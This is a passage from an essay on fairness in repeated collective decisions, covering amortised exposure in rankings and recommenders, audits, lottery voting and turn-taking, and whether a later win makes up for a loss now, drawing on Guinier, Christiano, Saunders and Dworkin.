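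Biega and colleagues simulated this with Airbnb listings from Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong. When only the top result got attention and quality was no constraint, unfairness fell almost to zero once in every *n* searches, where *n* is the number of listings (1,728 for Geneva). When the system always ranked by relevance, unfairness grew steadily. A strict quality limit could prevent any correction. In synthetic data where relevance fell exponentially, the system had to keep the original order unless it could give up more than half the quality score. On a question-and-answer site, where each person appeared in few rankings, balancing the totals took longer.

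The operator must also decide whose total to keep. If it adds up relevance by brand instead of by product, larger organisations get more exposure. Biega and colleagues treat that choice as a policy decision.

The 2018 measure from Biega and colleagues adds up everyone's deviations, so it can hide one person's large loss. In *What's in a Query* (2025), Balagopalan, Wang, Biega and colleagues instead try to reduce the largest deviation. On a dataset of doctors, their method reduced it by 70%, compared with 28% for the 2018 method. On three other datasets the two methods did about equally well, and the older method remained better on its own measure. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) replaces total exposure with the total income that exposure brings. Income seems closer to what a seller cares about, but the platform needs to know or estimate it.

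Platforms may also have more information about the future than a chatbot does. Teh notes that they often plan featured items in batches, using past logs and forecasts. If a forecast is good enough, the platform can use the stronger offline guarantees for the whole batch.

Some recommenders give turns to goals instead of people. Bachmann and colleagues describe SCRUF-D, in which each software agent represents one idea of fairness, chosen by experts. One might promote small publishers and another local authors. For each recommendation, a voting rule first selects the agents that suit the occasion. A second rule then combines their preferred rankings with the recommender's own. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the agents could represent groups of stakeholders instead. An operator could make the totals proportional by selecting agents with a rule that keeps a running total.

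Developers could also let a language model mediate between the agents. *Fair Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which mediation sometimes favoured marginalised groups, while a voting rule tended to raise overall utility. The comparison tested only one voting rule, so it provides little evidence about proportional ones.

### Policies that remember

*Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Parand Alamdari, Soroush Ebadian and Ariel Procaccia, looks for one policy to serve people who want different things from a system that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. This makes it possible to rank a policy for each person by the fraction of all possible policies she likes less, without putting different people's utilities on a common scale. The paper uses these rankings to adapt voting methods such as approval voting, as well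 as a condition that gives each group a veto over a fraction of the possible policies roughly equal to its share of the people.

A policy of this kind usually responds only to the current situation. If every Friday looks the same, it can either choose the same item every week or draw lots. It can take turns only if the situation includes information about the past. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2024), by Alamdari, Toryn Klassen, Elliot Creager and Sheila McIlraith, distinguishes fairness at the end of a process from fairness at every moment or at regular intervals, and shows how memory helps a system learn fair policies. The residents' greedy sequence repeats every ten weeks, so a counter from 1 to 10 is enough memory for their system until the shares change.

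Bachmann and colleagues think that complex collective procedures are usually infeasible while a system is running, and that people's input should be turned into general principles beforehand. But updating a total takes only a few additions. Finding out what everyone wants each time takes more work, and stored preferences or models of the voters can reduce that work.

### Privacy and audits

A detailed record can reveal how people vote. If Ann's Phragmén load rises after a picnic, she must have approved the picnic. Storing only the totals for groups A, B and C would protect her, but it would lose the guarantees for alliances that nobody named in advance. A better compromise is to store individual loads privately, show each person only her own, and publish the winners and group totals.

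Deleting old ballots protects privacy too, but it makes the system harder to audit. The loads are enough to choose the next winner, but not to check whether an agreeing group got what it was due. An independent auditor could keep the ballots for a limited period, check the decisions against EJR+, which can be tested quickly, and then delete the ballots. Lotteries also need a check, because an operator could keep drawing until it liked the result. To avoid suspicion of this, the operator can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the random number in advance and reveal the number afterwards.

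An audit's result also depends on how it defines a win. Suppose one dentist comes first in four searches for good dentists, and an equally good one comes first in four searches for rude dentists. An audit that only counts attention would score them the same. Balagopalan and colleagues call this *fairwashing*, and propose giving attention from negative searches a negative value. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova and Klimov, 2026) finds a similar problem when software agents contact people who may not want to hear from them. In a model based on a survey of 2,499 people about dating platforms, equalising contact between groups left one group with 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per person as the other. The paper also shows that errors in estimating who welcomes contact can increase a group's exposure while directing it to the wrong people, so a less accurate system may look fairer.

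Auditors must also know the best achievable score. If two equally relevant flats appear in one search and only the first gets attention, each flat is half a unit from its fair share. No ranking could do better, but the raw score still looks unfair. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) rescales the measure of amortised attention so that the fairest possible result scores 0 and the least fair scores 1. This avoids penalising a system for unfairness that no ranking could prevent, but the second flat still got no attention, so auditors should publish the unscaled deficits as well.

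## Whether a later win makes up for a loss now

With a well-kept running total, a member of group C who loses tonight can look up when her group is next due to win. She may still doubt that a win in three weeks makes up for tonight's loss, and no audit can settle that. The answer depends partly on why repeated losses give a group grounds for complaint.

### Why a permanent minority has a complaint

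In *The Tyranny of the Majority*, the civil rights lawyer Lani Guinier describes a 1980s lawsuit in Phillips County, Arkansas. Black residents were 53% of the population but 44% of the electorate. Candidates for county-wide office needed more than half the votes, and if nobody got them, a run-off was held two weeks later. Because voting split closely along racial lines, a Black candidate could lead the first round with 44% and then lose to the one remaining white candidate. No Black candidate had won a county-wide election that century. Guinier's side lost the case, and the majority of voters kept all of the power.

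The problem, she argues again in *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, is that majority rule is fair only when majorities change. Winners who may be outvoted later have a reason to treat the losers as they would want to be treated, but a permanent majority doesn't. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, she therefore makes taking turns central to representation. She had asked her four-year-old son what six children should play if four wanted tag and two wanted hide-and-seek, and he said they would play both, tag first.

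For places like Phillips County, she favours cumulative voting, in which people may give several of their votes to one candidate. If there are five seats and each voter has five votes, 44% of the voters could secure two seats. That gives them a turn at being represented, but they may still lose every decision if the council decides everything by three votes to two.

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, holds that persistent minorities weaken a democracy's legitimate authority. He bases that authority on *public equality*, which means people can see that their society treats them as equals. An equal vote gives people little evidence of equal treatment if it never changes anything. Arash Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, goes further, arguing that majoritarianism itself conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power people have simply by being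 numerous.

These arguments show that C should win sometimes, but not how often. If the six children kept alternating, they would play each game equally often, although twice as many prefer tag. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders 2010) gives an example that supports a proportional split. Three quarters of a society care only about economic efficiency and one quarter care about beauty, and they face four decisions in which the two conflict. It seems unfair for the larger group to win all four. It also seems unfair to toss a coin each time or alternate, since a quarter of the people would then expect to win half the decisions. It seems right for the smaller group to win one of the four.

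### The argument for counting over time

Proportional totals answer the minority's complaint if four things are true:

1. Someone has to lose each decision, because the outcome can't be divided.
2. The people who lose now will still be there when their group wins.
3. The decisions are similar enough to set a win in one against a loss in another.
4. A later win makes up for an earlier loss.

If all four conditions hold, C can accept losing tonight as long as it wins a fifth of the decisions overall, but how well they hold varies by setting.

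| Case | Someone has to lose | The same people remain | The decisions are comparable | A later win makes up for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weekly programme | Yes | Mostly | Roughly | Yes, if it comes soon |
| A person who asks a chatbot one question | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Demolishing the residents' old hall | Yes | Mostly, but future residents are absent | Doubtful | In part at best |
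| Whether Ann may practise her religion | No | Yes | No | No |

In the weekly programme, C wins in week 3 under the greedy rule and then not again until week 8. If 1% of the residents move away each week, 96% of the members of C who lose in week 4 will still be there for the next win. If the programme belonged to an online service that lost 30% of its users between decisions, only 24% would. The share who remain therefore depends on how long the wait is compared with how long people stay.

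The residents' decisions also differ in importance, but living together helps to even this out. Christiano (2011) argues in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that an equal say is especially suitable in a "common world", where nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with everyone else's. People in such a world have roughly equal stakes overall, even if one person cares more about the lift and another about the garden. An apartment building is a small and incomplete common world, but the users of a chatbot may have almost nothing in common.

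Suppose a member of group C asks a chatbot one question, and the system follows group A's view of what a good answer should contain. The next answer that follows C's view goes to someone else. C as a group still gets its correct share of answers, but the member who asked the first question gains nothing from that.

The best remaining defence of the system to someone who uses it once is that she might have arrived at a different moment. If she is equally likely to arrive at any point in the greedy sequence, she has a 20% chance of getting an answer that suits her. So for people who come only once, a running total is a lottery decided by when they arrive. Even that chance disappears if every conversation restarts the sequence. Institutions that want to appear in a university chatbot's answers do benefit from a later appearance, because they have a stake in every conversation.

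Suppose C wants to demolish the old hall and everyone else wants to keep it. If the question comes up every year and C gets its way one year in five, the hall will be gone within five years, because demolition is irreversible and C needs to win only once. A lottery with a 20% chance of demolition each year has the same flaw, since the hall would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten years.

Saunders recognizes that defeated groups might keep bringing a proposal back in the hope of getting lucky, and suggests protecting each result for a fixed period. This slows the process but doesn't remove the bias. Even if the association draws lots only once every ten years, the hall still has only a 33% chance of surviving five draws.

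It is also hard to say what would compensate the hall's supporters. A weighted total can represent the exchange if they would accept 50 film nights in place of the hall, but no weight is correct if they would refuse any number. Some of the people who lose most may not have moved in yet. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want the interests of people who can't take part to count too, with the whole electorate acting as trustee for future generations, but a schedule of turns for present residents leaves those interests out.

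Suppose A wants to stop Ann, a member of C, from practising her religion for a month, and offers C an extra film night in return. Nobody has to lose, because each resident can decide about her own religion. Religious practice is a basic right, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat basic rights as covering decisions in which only one person or group has a stake. On their principle, Ann alone should make this decision.

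A rule that gives decisions only to groups with a stake would reach the right result when only Ann has one. But suppose the system gives her neighbours a 5% share because of their discomfort. If Ann is half a win ahead, her share of 0.95 brings her deficit to 0.45. If the neighbours' deficit is already 0.6, it rises to 0.65, and the greedy rule lets them decide. Ann's freedom of religion would then depend on how often she had won in the past.

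Christiano explains why a later gain can't simply make up for such a loss. He imagines a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in one or two elections. The harm is small compared with the value of respecting a democratic decision, yet the decision clearly should not stand. He concludes that a democratic body has no authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights. An extra vote in a later election might be decent compensation, but it would not make the original ban legitimate.

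### Equality over a lifetime or at each moment

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether equality should hold only over people's whole lives or also at particular times. *Relational and Distributive Equality* (2023) describes the first view, which usually compares complete lives. Under it, a person who is poor at 20 and rich at 60 need not be worse off than someone who is rich at 20 and poor at 60. This view supports counting wins over time, because a gain in one period can make up for a loss in another.

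*Equality and time* (Dennis McKerlie, 1989) challenged the view that only equality over whole lives matters, using a case philosophers call *changing places egalitarianism*. In this case, nobles and peasants regularly swap positions, so that everybody's life is equally good on the whole. Many people would still object to such a society. McKerlie and Larry Temkin took such examples to show that inequality between people at the same time can be bad in itself. The sequence that gives A the first 50 weeks, B the next 30 and C the last 20 is a milder case of the same kind.

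Critics reply that these examples are persuasive for other reasons. Nobles give orders to peasants, and it is bad to live under someone's orders even if one will give them later. When two friends take turns choosing a film, only one gets her way each time, but hardly anybody would call this unjust. Some critics would replace the concern for equality with a concern for whoever is badly off, because a person who is hungry today needs food today, whatever she will have next year.

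I find the critics' explanation more convincing for decisions like the residents'. Whether a later win makes up for a loss now depends on what happens to people while they wait. A member of C who watches A's film is not under A's control and is not suffering. But if A managed the whole building for five years before C managed it for two, C's members would spend those five years with A in charge of their homes.

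When there is only one item to choose, one group gets all of it under any rule, so equality at each moment would not justify proportionality in every decision. Anyone who wants equality at particular times must therefore measure it over a longer period, such as ten weeks, which is a reason to keep waits short.

The same question about time affects Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to distribute power by stakes. They prove a theorem about weighted majority voting. Let *I*(*x*) be how well an option *x* serves a person's interests, and let *f* be a function that gives extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. When the choice is between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has the weight

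|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

If everyone votes according to his or her interests, the winner is the option with the larger sum of *f*(*I*) over all the people.

If each win is worth 1 to each member of the winning group and *I* covers only tonight, every resident's vote has the same weight and A wins every week. Power in proportion to stakes therefore does not protect a permanent minority by itself. The result changes if *I* is 1 plus the person's wins so far, including tonight's, and *f* is the natural logarithm. In week 1, A's members have a combined weight of 50 × ln 2 ≈ 34.7 and C's have 13.9, so A wins. By week 5, A has won three times and B once, so their weights have fallen to 11.2 and 12.2. C's is still 13.9, so C wins. The principle leads to something like turn-taking only if past wins count as part of how well off people are now.

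### The argument for a say in every decision

There is also an argument that no later win can make up for a loss now. Whoever uses power over people must be able to justify it to them at the time. People with no real say in a decision have not received that justification, and a fair say is proportional to their numbers or stakes. So every decision must give every group a proportional say.

Yuxin Su (2019) compares democracy to a game, which is fair only if the losers can see it as fair, and concludes that an ideal democracy should be justifiable even to groups that always lose. Saunders adds that people want to count in a decision, which is different from wanting to get their way. If they cared only about results, a kind dictator who gave each group its due would satisfy them.

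However, a justification given now can refer to the past. A can tell C, "You chose last week, so we choose tonight." That is a good reason, and it doesn't require C to have any say in tonight's choice. It isn't a good reason to give someone who is using the system for the first time, or people who are about to lose their hall. The argument for a say in every decision is therefore strongest in cases like these, where counting over time is hardest to justify.

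It is also unclear what a proportional say could be when the choice is indivisible. A proportional number of votes is not enough. In 1958 the European Economic Community gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a decision needed 12. The other countries' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the outcome. As Saunders notes, Luxembourg had no power, even though it held about 6% of the votes.

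### Lottery voting and its critics

The usual reply is that a single choice can at least give each group a proportional chance. In *lottery voting*, everyone votes and one ballot drawn at random decides the matter. The name comes from the legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar (1984), who proposed the method for electing representatives. Saunders extends it to decisions that a group makes directly.

Saunders compares choosing a voting rule with choosing whom to rescue. If a rescuer can save either one person or five others, she could toss a coin, save the five, or hold a lottery that gives the five a 5/6 chance. In voting, these correspond to giving each option an equal chance, majority rule and lottery voting. Saunders thinks the weighted lottery is easier to defend in politics than in rescues, because in many political conflicts neither outcome is worse overall. For example, if five units of benefit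 can be split between two equal groups as 3 and 2 or as 2 and 3, there is no correct answer for the majority to find.

He recommends lottery voting only where a persistent minority would otherwise always lose, the dispute is about interests more than facts, and no option is terrible. When majorities change from one issue to the next, he thinks majority rule is fair and likely to satisfy more people.

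Saunders rejects taking turns as impractical for two reasons. Groups are not fixed, so it is unclear whose turn it is, and each group would try to bring up important matters on its own turn. Later work has largely solved the first problem, since sequential Phragmén needs no list of groups. The second is still a good reason to include some randomness, but a lottery over whole sequences of decisions can do that and still give each group a proportional share of wins over time. Saunders says that even a minority that has lost every vote so far can enter the next one with a real chance of winning. That is true, but if the same people remain, a proportional rule could also have given them some wins already.

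Saunders answers several other objections:

- *Extremists might win.* He replies that unjust policies should be off the menu whoever supports them, and that a system can require, say, 10% support before an option has any chance. Such a threshold would also exclude a harmless group of nine residents for ever.
- *The better argument might lose.* David Miller put to him a case in which debate moves opinion from an even split to 75–25, yet the smaller side may still win the draw. Saunders replies that if debate moves opinion from 90–10 to 60–40, majority rule gives the persuasive side nothing. Under lottery voting, every person it persuades raises its chances.
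- *Nobody has a reason to compromise.* This objection, which he credits to Clare Chambers, seems the most serious.

The earlier example shows why. The compromise is worth 0.6 to everyone, while a group's own item is worth 1 to that group and 0 to the others. All 100 residents would do better, on average, if everyone voted for the compromise than if everyone voted for their own item. But each ballot has a 1% chance of being drawn, and if it is, its owner gets 1 if she named her own item and only 0.6 if she named the compromise. Each person therefore does better by voting for her own item, whatever the others do, so the compromise gets no votes.

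Saunders suggests public voting, which would let groups see whether others keep their promises to support a compromise. That could work for a residents' association. An AI system that knows everyone's preferences could pick the compromise itself, as Blair and Larson's method does.

### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

Some disagreements seem unsuitable for any kind of sharing. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a country divided over abortion. Parliament could forbid it to women born in even years and allow it to women born in odd years, so that each side gets part of what it wants. Dworkin calls such compromises *checkerboard laws* and expects nearly everyone to reject them.

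Dworkin finds this hard to explain by fairness or justice. The compromise could give each side influence in proportion to its numbers, and a person who thinks every ban on abortion is unjust ought to prefer a law that bans only some abortions to a complete ban. He explains it instead by a separate value, *integrity*, which requires a community to treat all its members according to one coherent set of principles. He doesn't object to arbitrary divisions on matters of policy, such as a rule that bans parking on alternate sides of the street on alternate days.

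A running total can produce a checkerboard without anyone intending it. Suppose an AI system moderates the residents' online forum. A and B, with 80 members, want it to remove posts that mock religion, and C wants it to leave them up. If the system takes turns, it removes four such posts and leaves the fifth. The author of the fourth post can ask why the fifth is still there, and the only answer is that it was C's turn. Lottery voting on each post would have the same problem. The weekly programme avoids it because everyone is offered the same film.

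Saunders replies that majority rule can be incoherent too. Suppose a country can afford any two of lower taxes, more spending on education and more spending on defence, but not all three. A different majority may vote for each. He suggests voting on connected measures together, as the residents could for their courtyard. He says that a society that shares power fairly will lose some coherence. This is a good answer for budgets, but it doesn't help the person whose post was deleted, who complains that the system treated her differently from someone who had done the same thing.

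Robert Westmoreland disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that only integrity condemns the unequal treatment in checkerboard laws. If he is right, the objection is harder to avoid, because people who reject Dworkin's theory of law can still think that a system should not treat like cases differently without a reason connected to the people involved.

A third reply is to share power over the rule instead of over each case. The association could draw one ballot, adopt that person's view of mocking posts, and apply it to every post for a year, so that everyone who posts that year gets the same treatment. But if it draws again each January, a post may be forbidden in December and allowed a month later even though nobody has changed their mind. That might be tolerable for a rule about the length of posts, but on a matter of principle, people who lose are entitled to a reason that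 a random draw can't give them.

### Decisions that should not go by turns

Some decisions therefore don't belong in any system of turns, and they need different procedures.

| Decision | What should govern it |
|---|---|
| A person's basic rights | The person's own choice, within fixed limits that an independent body enforces |
| How to treat like cases | One published rule for everyone, adopted after open debate and a vote, and open to revision |
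| A question of fact | Evidence and qualified advice |
| An irreversible choice with high stakes | Delay or a reversible trial, then a high threshold of support |

Questions of fact are on the list because dividing these decisions among groups makes mistakes more likely. If 101 residents vote on whether the roof is safe, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a randomly drawn ballot. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem. An engineer's inspection would probably be more reliable than either method.

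A two-thirds threshold would stop C from demolishing the hall on its own, and the association could still reconsider every year. But a high threshold favours leaving things as they are, and inaction is sometimes irreversible too. If the hall will collapse without repairs, the association should first look for the cheapest step that keeps both options open, such as propping up the roof. The people who finally lose could reasonably receive extra weight in later decisions as partial compensation.

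A majority could abuse these exceptions by declaring that everything it cares about is a matter of principle. Christiano limits democratic authority only to protect democratic and liberal rights and an economic minimum. He argues that a longer list would include matters on which people disagree about what equal treatment requires. The association could likewise agree on a short list of exceptions in advance, with C's consent, and decide everything else by taking turns.

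The system should also leave decisions about basic rights out of the running total. If it recorded a win for C whenever it let Ann practise her religion, C would lose film nights in exchange for her freedom.
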